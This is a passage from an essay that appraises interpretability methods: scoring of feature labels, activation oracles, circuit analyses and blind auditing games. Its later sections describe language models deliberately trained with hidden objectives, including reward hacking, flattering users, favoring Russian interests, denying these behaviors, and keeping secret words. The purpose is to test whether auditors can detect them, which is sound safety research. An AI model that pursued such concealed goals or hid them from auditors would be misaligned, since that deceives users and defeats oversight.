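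Chen found no sign that the language models used the center cue. In a separate set of 50 features, each of three scorers had 16 passages on which the cue pointed to the wrong answer. All three correctly rejected the five non-activating passages with a marked center, and they accepted nine or ten of the 11 activating passages without a marked center. Sixteen passages per scorer are too few to be conclusive. It is also unclear whether the models used the number of marks. They did better on features where the counting rule did better, but features that activate sharply might be easier for both the models and the rule.

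Chen tested whether scorers can use a label at all by cutting 64-token passages from ordinary web text so that the peak could fall anywhere. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text. Its simulation score averaged 0.331 over 49 features, but fell to 0.013 when Chen gave each feature another feature's label. The best rule based on a fixed position scored 0.015. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, also did much better with the right labels (0.194 against 0.019).

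This is good evidence that the labels contain information about when the features activate. But the labels are far from complete, since a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in activation. The same scorer averaged 0.478 for the same features on Neuronpedia's centered passages. Part of the difference may come from the cue, but the two sets of passages also differed in length and in the share that activated the feature.

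People who compare labels care more about the order of the scores than about their level. Chen did not show that the cues change the order. Features that scored well on the centered passages mostly scored well on ordinary text too (rank correlation 0.73). But the scores were a poor guide to which label was best for a given feature. When Chen split each set of test passages in half, the top-scoring label differed between the halves for 25% of the features in one set and 31% in the other. Ten passages per feature are apparently too few to pick the best label.

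Chen's remedy for fuzzing follows from a short proof. Let D be the total variation distance between the patterns of marks on the two kinds of passage, which is 0 if the patterns are equally common in both and 1 if they never overlap. The best possible rule that uses only the marks has a balanced accuracy of

½ × (1 + D)

If the software gave each non-activating passage the marks of a randomly chosen activating one, D would be zero and every such rule would do no better than guessing. Chen derived this fix but did not build a test with it. In the meantime, Chen asks researchers to report the best explanation-free rule's score alongside every score, and to treat a score as evidence about a label only if it exceeds that rule's score and falls when the labels are shuffled.

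### High scores for untrained networks

Even a clean test can support the wrong conclusion. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE, then scored the labels by fuzzing.

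In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the random copies overlapped. In the smallest ones the trained network did better, which agrees with an earlier study of networks with a single layer. For comparison, Heap and colleagues also replaced each token's input with fresh random numbers every time the token appeared. The fuzzing scores then fell almost to chance, so the test can fail. (This is also mildly reassuring about Chen's cues. If Heap and colleagues' passages contained them, a scorer that relied on the marks should have done well here too.)

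The likely reason is simple. A random network still receives the same numbers each time the word "round" appears, and it passes on a scrambled but consistent version of them. An SAE can pick out that version, and "the word 'round'" is then a correct label for the feature. Heap and colleagues checked how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ q log q

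where q is each token's share of the feature's total activation. A feature that activates on a single token has an entropy of zero. In trained networks the entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In random networks it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way.

Anyone who cites the score as evidence of what a model has learned therefore has to report the result for a copy with random weights too, and preferably some measure of whether the features do more than detect particular words. Heap and colleagues recommend reporting both.

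### Checking the scorer against people and other models

In the C2R study, Jin and colleagues compared their scorer, GPT-5-mini, with three people who had high-school-level English. For each of 30 features, each person studied the activating passages, described the pattern, and then predicted which of 15 new passages would activate the feature. On average, 97.3% of a person's 450 predictions matched the model's. The feature scores from people and from the model had an average correlation of 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 for the three annotators.

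Jin and colleagues conclude that GPT-5-mini is a suitable stand-in for a human judge. That is a fair reading, but it doesn't show that either the model or the human judges are accurate. In the same study, GPT-5-mini's predictions were right about 92% of the time for the two kinds of SAE that supplied the 30 features. If these features were typical, the model was wrong on about 8% of the predictions. People disagreed with it on only 2.7%, so they would have corrected at most about a third of its mistakes and shared the rest.

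Some shared mistakes may come from the SAE itself. Jin and colleagues describe features with arbitrary gaps, such as one for words that start with S that doesn't activate on "short" or "small" because narrower features activate on those words instead. No sensible person or model would guess the gap from the passages that activate the feature. A low score can therefore come from the SAE, the explainer or the scorer, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

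Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a tool to separate these causes. The tool uses agreement among models as a substitute for ground truth. Llama, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each describe the feature. The software splits the descriptions into phrases and groups similar ones. If m of the three models contribute to a group, and w is the group's total weight (each model's phrases have a combined weight of 1), then

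consensus = ⅓ × Σ w × (m − 1) / 2

where the sum runs over the groups. Suppose each model writes a single phrase. The consensus is 1 if all three phrases are similar, one third if only two are, and 0 if none are.

Kim and colleagues compare this with qualitative research, where several people code the same interviews and check whether they agree. As with any measure of reproducibility, coders can agree and still be wrong. That risk may be greater here, because language models learn from much of the same text and may have the same habits. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the models may share biases, so they also use detection, fuzzing and a comparison of meanings as a second check. But Llama, which did the detection and fuzzing, also wrote one of the explanations.

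Three interpretability researchers used the tool to diagnose 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9B. Each gave 85 to 106 features a final diagnosis by hand, and a classifier extended those decisions to the rest. In all three sets of results, roughly half the features were well explained and more than 40% activated on passages with no coherent pattern. A better explainer would not help with the latter group, because they have no pattern to describe.

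To check these diagnoses, one of the tool's developers diagnosed 233 of the features with help from Claude Opus 4.8, and Kim and colleagues used the results as a reference. They compared the other diagnoses with it using macro-F1, which scores each of the five possible diagnoses, counting both missed cases and false ones against it, and averages the five scores. A rule that used only the automatic scores and default cutoffs reached 0.36, the individual researchers reached 0.37 to 0.41, and the three researchers together reached 0.62. The rule labeled 58% of the incoherent features "well explained", although a stricter cutoff might have caught more of them.

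Voting contributed little to the jump to 0.62. The researchers' hand labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65, while the classifier's extensions of them scored only 0.23 to 0.29. Pooling helped mainly because it replaced the classifier's guesses with somebody's hand label. The reference is also weak because, as Kim and colleagues say, it reflects one author's interpretation and is not independent ground truth. That author worked from the same screens as the researchers, including the models' consensus, so the study cannot show how often that consensus is wrong.

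Consensus among the models can also influence the people who check it. One researcher usually read the models' shared phrases before the passages. For one feature, the phrase was "missing", and the researcher found few matches at first. On a second look, "citation omitted" seemed to fit, and the researcher decided that the phrase explained the feature well. Kim and colleagues call this anchoring and advise people to read the evidence first, much as fingerprint examiners start with the latent print. The researcher may still have been right about "missing", but nobody can confirm that without ground truth.

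### Models that describe activations directly

The explainers described so far use text that activates a feature, while newer tools take the network's activations as input. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained copies of language models to answer ordinary questions about the original models' activations, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

The question contains a placeholder for each set of activations. At an early layer, the software adds the activations v to the oracle's own activations h at that point:

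h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The vertical bars mean the length of a list of numbers treated as an arrow. The formula keeps the direction of v but rescales it to the length of h, so that activations from different sources have comparable strength.

The oracles were trained on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about hidden instructions at the start of a conversation, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest were requests for the words just before or after the activations. During training, an oracle received a correction on every answer, which meets one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skill, quick feedback. An explainer in the standard procedure gets no correction when its labels are wrong.

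An oracle can also make things up. Karvonen and colleagues checked for this most directly by asking about secrets they knew. They used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a word without saying it. The oracle received activations from a conversation that did not mention the word, and then had to name it. It was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On another test, where models followed secret encoded instructions, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. For each test, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two versions of the question and reported results for the one that did better on separate validation prompts.

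A score of 21% is impressive for an oracle that was not trained on any secret-keeping model, but someone who relied on its answers to the word test would be misled, or learn nothing, about four times out of five. The test rightly counts an invented word as an error. However, it covers only short answers, so it would not detect false details in a longer description.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists problems with current oracles, including hallucination, vagueness and the difficulty of verifying that an answer is faithful to the activations. A subtler problem it lists is text inversion, in which an oracle uses the activations to reconstruct the passage the model was reading and then answers from that passage. The answer might be correct but reveal nothing about the model beyond what it had read. The secret words partly avoid this problem because they were not in the passage.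 In a further test, Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle only the difference between a model's activations before and after extra training, which removes much of what comes from the passage. The oracle could often tell that the training had involved, for example, risky financial advice.

Natural-language autoencoders have a built-in check on their descriptions. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, one model turns an activation into a text description, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both models when the reconstruction is close to the original activation, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions.

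The second model could not reconstruct the activation from a description that said nothing about it, so a good reconstruction is evidence that the text carries information. It is weaker evidence that each statement in the text is true, because a false detail can remain if it does little harm to the reconstruction. The two models also train together, so they could come to use some phrases with meanings that a human reader would not guess. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that the descriptions read as plausible interpretations and became more informative during training by the researchers' own measures, but plausible and informative text can still contain invented details. One way to look for them would be to delete one statement at a time and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. If deleting a statement made no difference, this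 check would provide no support for it.

### A witness or an instrument

A language model that explains features can be judged like an expert witness. It has "experience" of a kind, since it has processed far more text than any person. Under the committee note to Rule 702, such a witness should explain how experience led to the conclusion, and a language model can produce such an explanation on request for any label, right or wrong. But that explanation is more output from the same model and may not describe how it arrived at the label. Carlson's shifting reasons counted against him because people expect a witness to give the reasons he used. Consistent reasons from a language model would be much weaker evidence in its favor than consistent reasons from a human witness.

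American rulemakers have considered extending the expert-witness standard to machines. Under proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, a court could admit machine-generated evidence without an expert only if it met the reliability requirements of Rule 702 (*Proposed Rule of Evidence 707*, 2026). The rule would cover only evidence that would be subject to Rule 702 if a human witness gave it. One example, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, was an AI report that a doctor had missed a diagnosis. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department opposed, and public comment ended on February 16, 2026. The proposal was on the committee's agenda again in May 2026 (U.S. Courts, *Evidence Rules Agenda Book*, 2026). The committee decided not to advance it, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE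 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates that no version could take effect for more than three years. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported in August that the committee planned a small conference on the draft in the fall, and that the American Bar Association opposed the rule as redundant.

The alternative is to treat the model as an instrument, like a breath-alcohol tester, and judge it by how often it is wrong on items with known answers, ignoring its reasons. Testing people this way is slow, and even the 2011 fingerprint study had too few comparisons per examiner to support strong conclusions about any individual. Chen estimates that Jev could run detection on 100,000 features, with 100 passages each, for $58, which would produce ten million judgments by a single "examiner". When the question is whether a label predicts a feature's activations, the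 correct answers can be read from the network, so there is little excuse for not knowing the error rate.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an activation oracle to test whether a model believes that it is being evaluated or that it is in real use. Oracles tend to favor whichever option comes last, so the researchers ask the question with the options in both orders and average the difference between the oracle's scores for the two answers. They also take readings at three depths in the network. They correct the oracle as they would any instrument with a known bias, without having to trust its description of itself.

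An instrument's error rate applies only to one version of the model, with one prompt, on one kind of text, and a supplier may change the model without notice. Even an unchanged model can give slightly different readings. When Chen gave Jev identical inputs twice, fewer than 10% of the individual values matched exactly, although the two sets of readings were almost perfectly correlated. A model's errors also spread further than a person's would. A second fingerprint examiner can often catch the first one's false identification, but if one model labels a million features, a second copy of it will mostly repeat the first copy's mistakes.

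Treating the model as an instrument still seems clearly better than treating it as a witness, because researchers can then check its reliability easily. They can also use the model's stated reasons for ideas about what to test next. But the check is easy only when the answers are known, as they are for whether a feature activates on a passage and for secrets that somebody has planted. An oracle that finds 21% of secret words has no measured error rate on questions about what a model believes about its situation. To measure one, researchers would have to create models whose beliefs they already know and see how often the oracle identifies those beliefs correctly.

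## Circuit interpretation: when analysts disagree about the same network

A circuit interpretation covers many components, so an analyst can be right about each of them and still wrong about how they combine.

### Activation patching

Many circuits in language models consist mainly of attention heads, which are components that bring information from earlier words in a text to the current one. A head's attention weights show how much comes from each earlier word.

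A good model continues the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To see what one head contributes, an analyst also runs the model on "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", copies the head's output at the last word, and pastes it into the first run. This activation patch disturbs the original behavior, whereas the one in the Eiffel Tower example restored it.

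If "Anna" becomes more likely, the head was probably carrying the name. If nothing changes, the head may not affect the answer, or it may carry information that both prompts share, such as that the answer is the name mentioned first. The analyst needs another prompt with the names in a different order to tell which.

### Two readings of networks that combine rearrangements

Disagreements should be easiest to settle in small networks trained on a mathematical task, because researchers understand the task completely and can try every input. But two teams studied such networks and explained them differently. Lan and colleagues use the teams' dispute to argue for auditing.

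The task comes from group theory. A group is a set of operations in which any two combine into another one in the set, one operation changes nothing, and every operation can be undone. The six ways to rearrange three cards form a group. If you do rearrangement y and then rearrangement x, the result is again one of the six. The teams mostly used five cards, which have 120 rearrangements and so 14,400 ordered pairs. The network receives x and y as arbitrary symbols, with no information about what they stand for, and has to name the combined rearrangement.

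Each neuron adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The score of a candidate answer z is then, apart from a constant for each answer,

score(z) = Σ uᵢ(z) × max(0, lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y))

where the sum runs over the neurons and training sets all the l's, r's and u's. The question is what these numbers mean.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, read them as group representations. A representation assigns each operation a matrix (a square table of numbers) so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. If the three cards lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, every rearrangement is a rotation or a reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe. On this reading, the network looks up the matrices for x and y, multiplies them, and compares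 the product with each candidate answer using the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is 2 if the candidate is correct, 0 if it is off by a swap of two cards, and −1 if it is off by a rotation.

Their evidence looked strong. In the main five-card network, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and replacing the scores with an approximation based on those two reduced the test loss (a measure of error) by 70%. Only 11% of the activity in the largest group of neurons matched the matrix product, but removing that part raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

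Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same task and architecture and explained the network in terms of cosets. A coset here is a family such as "all rearrangements that take card 1 to place 2", which has two members for three cards and 24 for five. According to *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), Stander and colleagues noticed that each neuron's input numbers were nearly constant within cosets and added up to roughly zero exactly when the correct answer belonged to a particular family. An active neuron is therefore evidence that the answer is outside that family, and the network finds the answer by elimination.

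### How the two readings fit together

Wu and colleagues found a structure that both teams had missed. In the three-card case it is the triangle's corners. Draw a line through the triangle and record how far along it each corner lies, say p = 1, 0 and −1 for places 1, 2 and 3. There is one neuron for each combination of a card j and a place i, and its activity is

max(0, p[place from which x fills place i] − p[place where y puts card j])

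If the two places are the same, card j ends up in place i and the neuron is inactive. If the neuron is active, it subtracts its activity from the score of every answer that takes card j to place i and adds half that amount to the score of every other answer. Stander and colleagues described this elimination. The numbers also come from the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues described, because those matrices move the corners.

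Adding up the nine neurons gives the following scores, shown next to those from the trace formula. The scores are the same for all 36 pairs of inputs, except that the −1 goes to different swaps.

| Candidate answer | Trace formula | Corner circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 2 |
| Off by a swap (three candidates) | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 |
| Off by a rotation (two candidates) | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |

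The example helps explain why the evidence for the trace formula was less decisive than it looked. The formula accounts for 80% of the variation in the corner circuit's scores. Replacing those scores with the formula would also improve the network by raising the correct answer's lead over the best wrong one from 1.5 to 2. A network can therefore produce results like those of Chughtai and colleagues without computing the trace.

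Wu and colleagues prove that an input number fits the corner picture exactly when it has both properties the earlier teams reported. All the networks they examined had both, so both earlier teams had observed correctly. The teams disagreed only about the algorithm, though Lan and colleagues call their conclusions contradictory. Chughtai and colleagues had left the multiplication step largely unexplained, and Stander and colleagues had not shown that their eliminations were strong enough to single out the right answer. The trial judge in *Kumho Tire* had a similar concern about how Carlson got from what he saw on the tire to his conclusion.

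The corner picture also explains why networks learned one representation for five cards much more often than another with matrices of the same size, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Wu and colleagues calculate that a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common representation and 100 for the other. They already knew the frequencies, so their calculation explains the difference but did not predict it.

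Stander and colleagues had supported the coset reading with experiments on the network. Wu and colleagues repeated those experiments using addition on a clock with 53 hours. Cosets could not be the explanation there, because 53 is prime and so the group has no useful cosets. They averaged each figure over 128 runs.

| Change to the network | Accuracy, five cards | Accuracy, 53-hour clock |
|---|---|---|
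| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the numbers for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of the numbers for x only | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Count negative sums as positive | 100% | 99.88% |

The results are nearly the same, so they do little to support the coset reading. An experiment can support an explanation only if a rival explanation would have predicted a different result, and here the researchers needed a rival to notice the problem.

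### An explanation turned into a proof

Wu and colleagues did not ask readers to trust their own interpretation either. They wrote a program, called a verifier, that takes a network and an interpretation of it and calculates an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. It works in four steps:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the interpretation exactly.
2. Find the margin M by which the idealized network's correct answer beats the best wrong one.
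3. For each pair of inputs, calculate a limit L(x, y) on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones in a way that would hurt the correct answer.
4. Count the pairs for which M is larger than L(x, y).

For those pairs, the real network's errors are too small to overturn the correct answer. So

accuracy ≥ share of pairs (x, y) with M > L(x, y)

The interpretation saves work in the second step. In the corner circuit, the scores depend only on how a candidate differs from the correct answer, so the margin is the same for every pair and one run is enough to find it. The verifier's running time grows with the square of the number of rearrangements, whereas the time to test every input directly grows with the cube.

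A wrong interpretation lowers the guaranteed accuracy but cannot make the guarantee false. It gives an idealized network unlike the real one, so the limits in the third step are large. Wu and colleagues ran their automatic labeling several times on each network and kept the labels with the best guarantee. In most interpretability work, picking the best of several attempts would make the result suspect, but here it did no harm because the guarantee holds even if the labels are wrong.

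Researchers trained 100 networks on the five-card task. Direct testing took an average of 2.20 seconds per network and showed an average accuracy of essentially 100%. The verifier took 0.75 seconds, and the minimum accuracy it guaranteed averaged 50.4%. It guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but gave no guarantee for about half.

Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that 45 of the 100 networks did not fit the corner picture. In some, the neurons did not all use the same line through the corners, and in others, some combinations of card and place were missing. The average guarantee for the remaining 55 was 91.7%. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams reported, so without the verifier Wu and colleagues might have assumed that they understood them all. The share that did not fit was 48% for four cards and 78% for the group of 60 "even" rearrangements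 of five cards.

The coset interpretation guaranteed 0% for every network, but that does not show it is worthless. Wu and colleagues had to turn their rivals' informal description into a verifier themselves, and they say that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been too pessimistic. Although a high guarantee is strong evidence for an interpretation, a low one may only mean that the interpretation was poorly translated into a verifier.

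The method has limits even when it succeeds. It did not give meaningful guarantees about how confident the networks were in their answers. The 1.45 seconds saved per network also exclude the time spent finding the interpretation, which took the usual kind of skill. The researchers guessed one relation among the numbers by analogy with an earlier study, and one of them predicted that the vectors would form a set like the triangle's corners before anyone had checked. But users of the result don't need to know whether these researchers usually guess well, because the guarantee holds either way.

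### An agent compared with published circuits

Nobody has such a proof for the circuits that experts have described in language models. Researchers often test a new analyst on these circuits by comparing its answers with published ones. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this with an agent built on the language model Claude Opus 4.1, then examined whether the comparison was a fair test.

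They chose six published circuits, each with 8 to 64 components. The best known, which Wang and colleagues described in 2022, completes the sentence about Mary and John in GPT-2 small. Others predict the last letter of an acronym, pick a year later than a given one, recall the color of an object, or keep track of which box holds what. The agent received the list of components and 20 prompts, so it only had to say what each component did, not find the circuit.

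For each component, the agent looked at attention weights and at the words that the component's output favored. It then proposed several hypotheses, designed experiments that had to include patching, and revised its hypotheses until it judged them adequate. It made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component. Claude then grouped the components by function. A different model, GPT-5, matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the published descriptions for the same circuit. GPT-5 had to pick one, so random guessing would be right half the time on the year task, which has only two groups.

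The agent usually came fairly close to the published answers without matching them completely. A simpler system that saw a fixed set of results and answered once did about as well. Haklay and colleagues think the agent's ability to test its own ideas is an advantage that the scores don't measure. That may be so, but the scores provide no evidence that its experiments led to better conclusions.

The agent's report on head 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9) shows both strengths and weaknesses in its work. Wang and colleagues had called the head a "name mover", which copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence. The agent also found that the head attends to the person who is not acting and promotes that person's name. It tried new sentences and reported that the head does not respond in the same way to companies. But it concluded that the head encodes position instead of a particular name because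 its patches had not transferred specific names. As the Anna and Tom example shows, a patch can change nothing for more than one reason. The agent also wrote that the head's specialization "makes evolutionary sense", a claim that none of its experiments had tested.

### Errors in the answer key

Some disagreements between the agent and the experts turned out to stem from problems in the experts' analysis. In Pythia-160M, another small language model, Tigges and colleagues (2024) had labeled head 2.6 a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the word or part of a word just before the current one. The agent did not find this pattern consistently, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 texts from a large general collection. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

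With 150 texts, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the true figure could be close to half. Even 42% is probably far more than chance in a text with dozens of earlier tokens, so the label describes a real tendency. It may fit better in sentences like the one about Mary and John, the kind the original study examined. But a reader who took "previous-token head" literally would be wrong about most ordinary text.

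A larger check covered 40 "value fetcher" heads in the circuit that keeps track of boxes. According to the published description, these heads find the object in the box that the prompt asks about and copy it to the end. Four of the five people who wrote that description also worked on the new study, so they were checking their own labels. On 500 prompts, individual heads attended most to the correct object in 2% to 90% of cases, and only 12 of the 40 did so in more than half. For five heads, the output favored a wrong object from the prompt in more than half of the cases.

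The labels did better on a third test. Replacing a head's output with one from another prompt made the correct object noticeably more likely in at most 18% of cases, so the heads rarely seemed to be making the right answer less likely. But a head that did nothing would also pass this test. The description may be accurate for the group as a whole, but a user cannot learn from it what any one of the 40 heads does.

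### Did the agent already know the answers?

An analyst who has already seen the published answer can score well without any skill. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the Mary-and-John circuit without giving it tools or internet access. In its printed answer, Claude assigned 16 of the 18 heads to their published roles and made two wrong additions. GPT-5, which judged the agent's work, also recalled parts of the circuit.

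This would have been easy to miss. Claude never mentioned during its analysis that it recognized the task, mostly avoided the published terms, and got imperfect results even though it could recite most of the answers. One of the few open hints was the phrase "name mover" in a description of head 9.9 from the simpler system.

Claude said every time that it did not know the published findings on the box-tracking circuit, but it still guessed a general procedure much like the published one. Researchers have described only a few kinds of circuit in detail, so an informed guess can be close to correct.

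To find out whether the agent used its evidence at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with scrambled copies:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

At α = 0 the agent receives the real result, and at α = 1 it receives only the scrambled one. Both systems' accuracy on the Mary-and-John circuit changed little until α exceeded 0.7, then dropped sharply.

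The drop shows that the systems did not simply recite what they remembered. The flat part is harder to interpret. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to "Mary". At α = 0.5, "Mary" still receives at least 45%. Another word may receive as much in one prompt, but it will be a different word in the next, so an analyst who compares ten prompts could recover the pattern without remembering anything. The drop does not rule out memory either, because real results might help a model recognize a circuit it has read about, while scrambled ones would mislead it. Haklay and colleagues conclude only that memorization cannot fully explain the scores, which seems right.

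### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues also looked for a check that needs no published answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging them should hardly affect the model. A head has one set of weights that determines where it attends and another that determines what it passes on. They swapped each set separately between two heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed:

distance = ½ × (√JSD for where it attends + √JSD for what it passes on)

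The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero if they are identical. The results were averaged over 40 prompts for every pair of heads in a circuit.

They could then score any grouping of the heads. For each head, let a be its average distance to the others in its own group, and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

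(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the grouping's score is the average over all heads. A head whose own group is a fifth closer than the nearest other group scores 0.2. Random groupings score below zero, because b uses whichever other group happens to be nearest. They are therefore a better baseline than zero.

| Circuit | Random | Experts | Agent, average | Agent, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
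| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The year task is missing because several of its components are not attention heads.

Heads that the experts grouped together were more interchangeable than heads grouped at random, scoring 0.30 to 0.49 higher. This would be unlikely if the experts' groups were only plausible stories. Even on acronyms, where the random scores varied most, the gap was more than twice their typical spread. The experts also beat the agent's average on all five circuits, though only barely on colored objects. The score depends on the model's behavior, not on anyone's opinion, and the experts had not arranged their groups to do well on it. The result is therefore some evidence of real skill, of a kind that earlier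 studies of agreement between human labelers could not provide.

The scores are evidence about how the heads are grouped, not about the roles the experts assigned them. If someone swapped the descriptions of the name movers and the previous-token heads, every score would stay the same, so a team could sort the heads perfectly and still misunderstand what each group does.

Part of the experts' advantage might also come from grouping heads in nearby layers, whatever their function. In the GPT-2 circuit, the three name movers are in layers 9 and 10, four heads that suppress the wrong name are in layers 7 and 8, and four that detect repeated patterns are in layers 5 and 6. Swapping heads from distant layers probably disturbs a model more than swapping heads from nearby ones, so an analyst who sorted the heads by layer, without knowing what they did, might beat the random groupings too. A score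 for sorting by layer would be a useful addition, but Haklay and colleagues do not report one.

The scores are also low, given a maximum of 1. The agent's best run beat the experts on three of the five circuits. Choosing the best run by the same score inflates the agent's result, but the result still shows that the experts had not found the best possible grouping. The results come from teams that published successful analyses, so they don't measure an individual researcher's skill or how well the same experts would do on a circuit that was harder to understand.

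Haklay and colleagues also checked whether groupings that scored better on the swap test agreed more closely with the experts. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.32 and 0.74 for four circuits, but only 0.03 for Pythia-160M. They offer this as support for the swap test. That reasoning depends on agreement with the experts being a good sign, so the result cannot also count as independent support for the experts. The comparison with random groupings does not have this problem.

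### Published readings as ground truth

Chughtai and colleagues wrote that they could compare networks with "a known ground truth" because they had worked out the algorithm completely. Their reading had passed peer review and several experimental checks, but the follow-up found that it missed an essential step. Someone who used that reading to grade a new analyst in 2023 might have counted the corner picture as an error.

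The same problem affects any test that uses published circuits as its answer key. Suppose, with invented figures, that the published roles are correct for 17 of 20 heads. An analyst who gets all 20 right will agree with the key on only 17 and score 85%. A model that has memorized the publication will score 100% and rank above the analyst, even though it is wrong about three heads.

The published readings of head 2.6 and the value fetchers were too loose to serve as ground truth, and Claude recalled the Mary-and-John circuit, so its answers were not independent of the published ones. A head may also have more than one good description. "Copies the recipient's name" and "finds the person who is not acting" could both be reasonable for head 9.9, and a judge model has to decide whether the difference matters.

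Agreement with a published reading measures reproducibility, like agreement between two fingerprint examiners, but only if the second analyst has not seen the first one's answer. The readings are still useful as hypotheses, and would be more useful if analysts stated them in a form that others could check and count. The label "previous-token head" leaves readers to guess how reliable the pattern is. "Attends most to the previous token in 42% of 150 general texts" is less memorable, but anyone with a copy of the model can check it.

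## Blind tests in which analysts must find or predict a model's behavior

In an auditing game, one group of researchers plants a behavior in a model, and analysts who don't know what it is try to find it. Because the first group knows the answer, it can count the analysts' failures, much as a black-box study counts fingerprint examiners' errors. A published circuit is a poor test by comparison, because the published account may be wrong and the analysts may already have read it.

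### Four teams and one planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) proposed blind auditing games to check whether an audit would find a problem that exists. They trained a language model to pursue a secret goal, then challenged teams of researchers to uncover the goal. It was a form of reward hacking, in which a model pursues high scores in training instead of what its developers wanted the scores to measure. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

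An analyst who explains a behavior that everyone already knows about can keep trying explanations until one looks right. These teams had no such opportunity, so their success is better evidence of skill than most case studies. But four attempts say little about how often such a team would succeed. Suppose that every team has the same chance p of finding the objective. The lowest p that is compatible with the result, at the usual 95% level, is the one at which three or four successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

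4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.19

The highest is the one at which three or fewer successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

1 − p⁴ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.99

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 19% to 99%. Even this interval treats the teams as interchangeable, although they may have differed in skill and resources. All four also worked on the same model, so the result does not show how they would have done on a model with a different objective.

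More teams would narrow the interval, but Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* notes that recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible. It adds that human auditors vary in skill and cannot repeat a challenge once they know the answer. Anthropic's researchers gave the same challenge to an agent, a language model that could chat with the target model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent can repeat the challenge any number of times because it starts each attempt with no memory of the last.

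The agent found the objective in 13% of its runs and tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Pooling helps because only one agent has to have the right idea. Ten independent attempts, each with a 13% chance, would include at least one success about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). But somebody then has to use judgment to recognize the right answer among the ten reports.

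These percentages are hard to compare with the result for people, because one comes from single runs of an agent and the other from teams of researchers. Anthropic had also used the game to develop the agent as well as to test it, so the agent might do worse on a new game. The researchers found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning. Later tests with more models were less favorable to interpretability.

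### Fifty-six models with planted behaviors

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to test auditing tools on many models instead of one. It has 56 models, four for each of 14 planted behaviors. For example, some flatter every user, some subtly favor Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. None of the models readily admits to its behavior. The four versions of each behavior differ in whether the model learned it from documents that describe it or from conversations that show it, and in how firmly the model denies it.

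The analyst was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. By default it could only chat with the target model, and in each of 12 other settings it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten predictions, and another language model checked whether any of them described the planted behavior. In each setting, the agent made 16 attempts per target model, for a total of 896.

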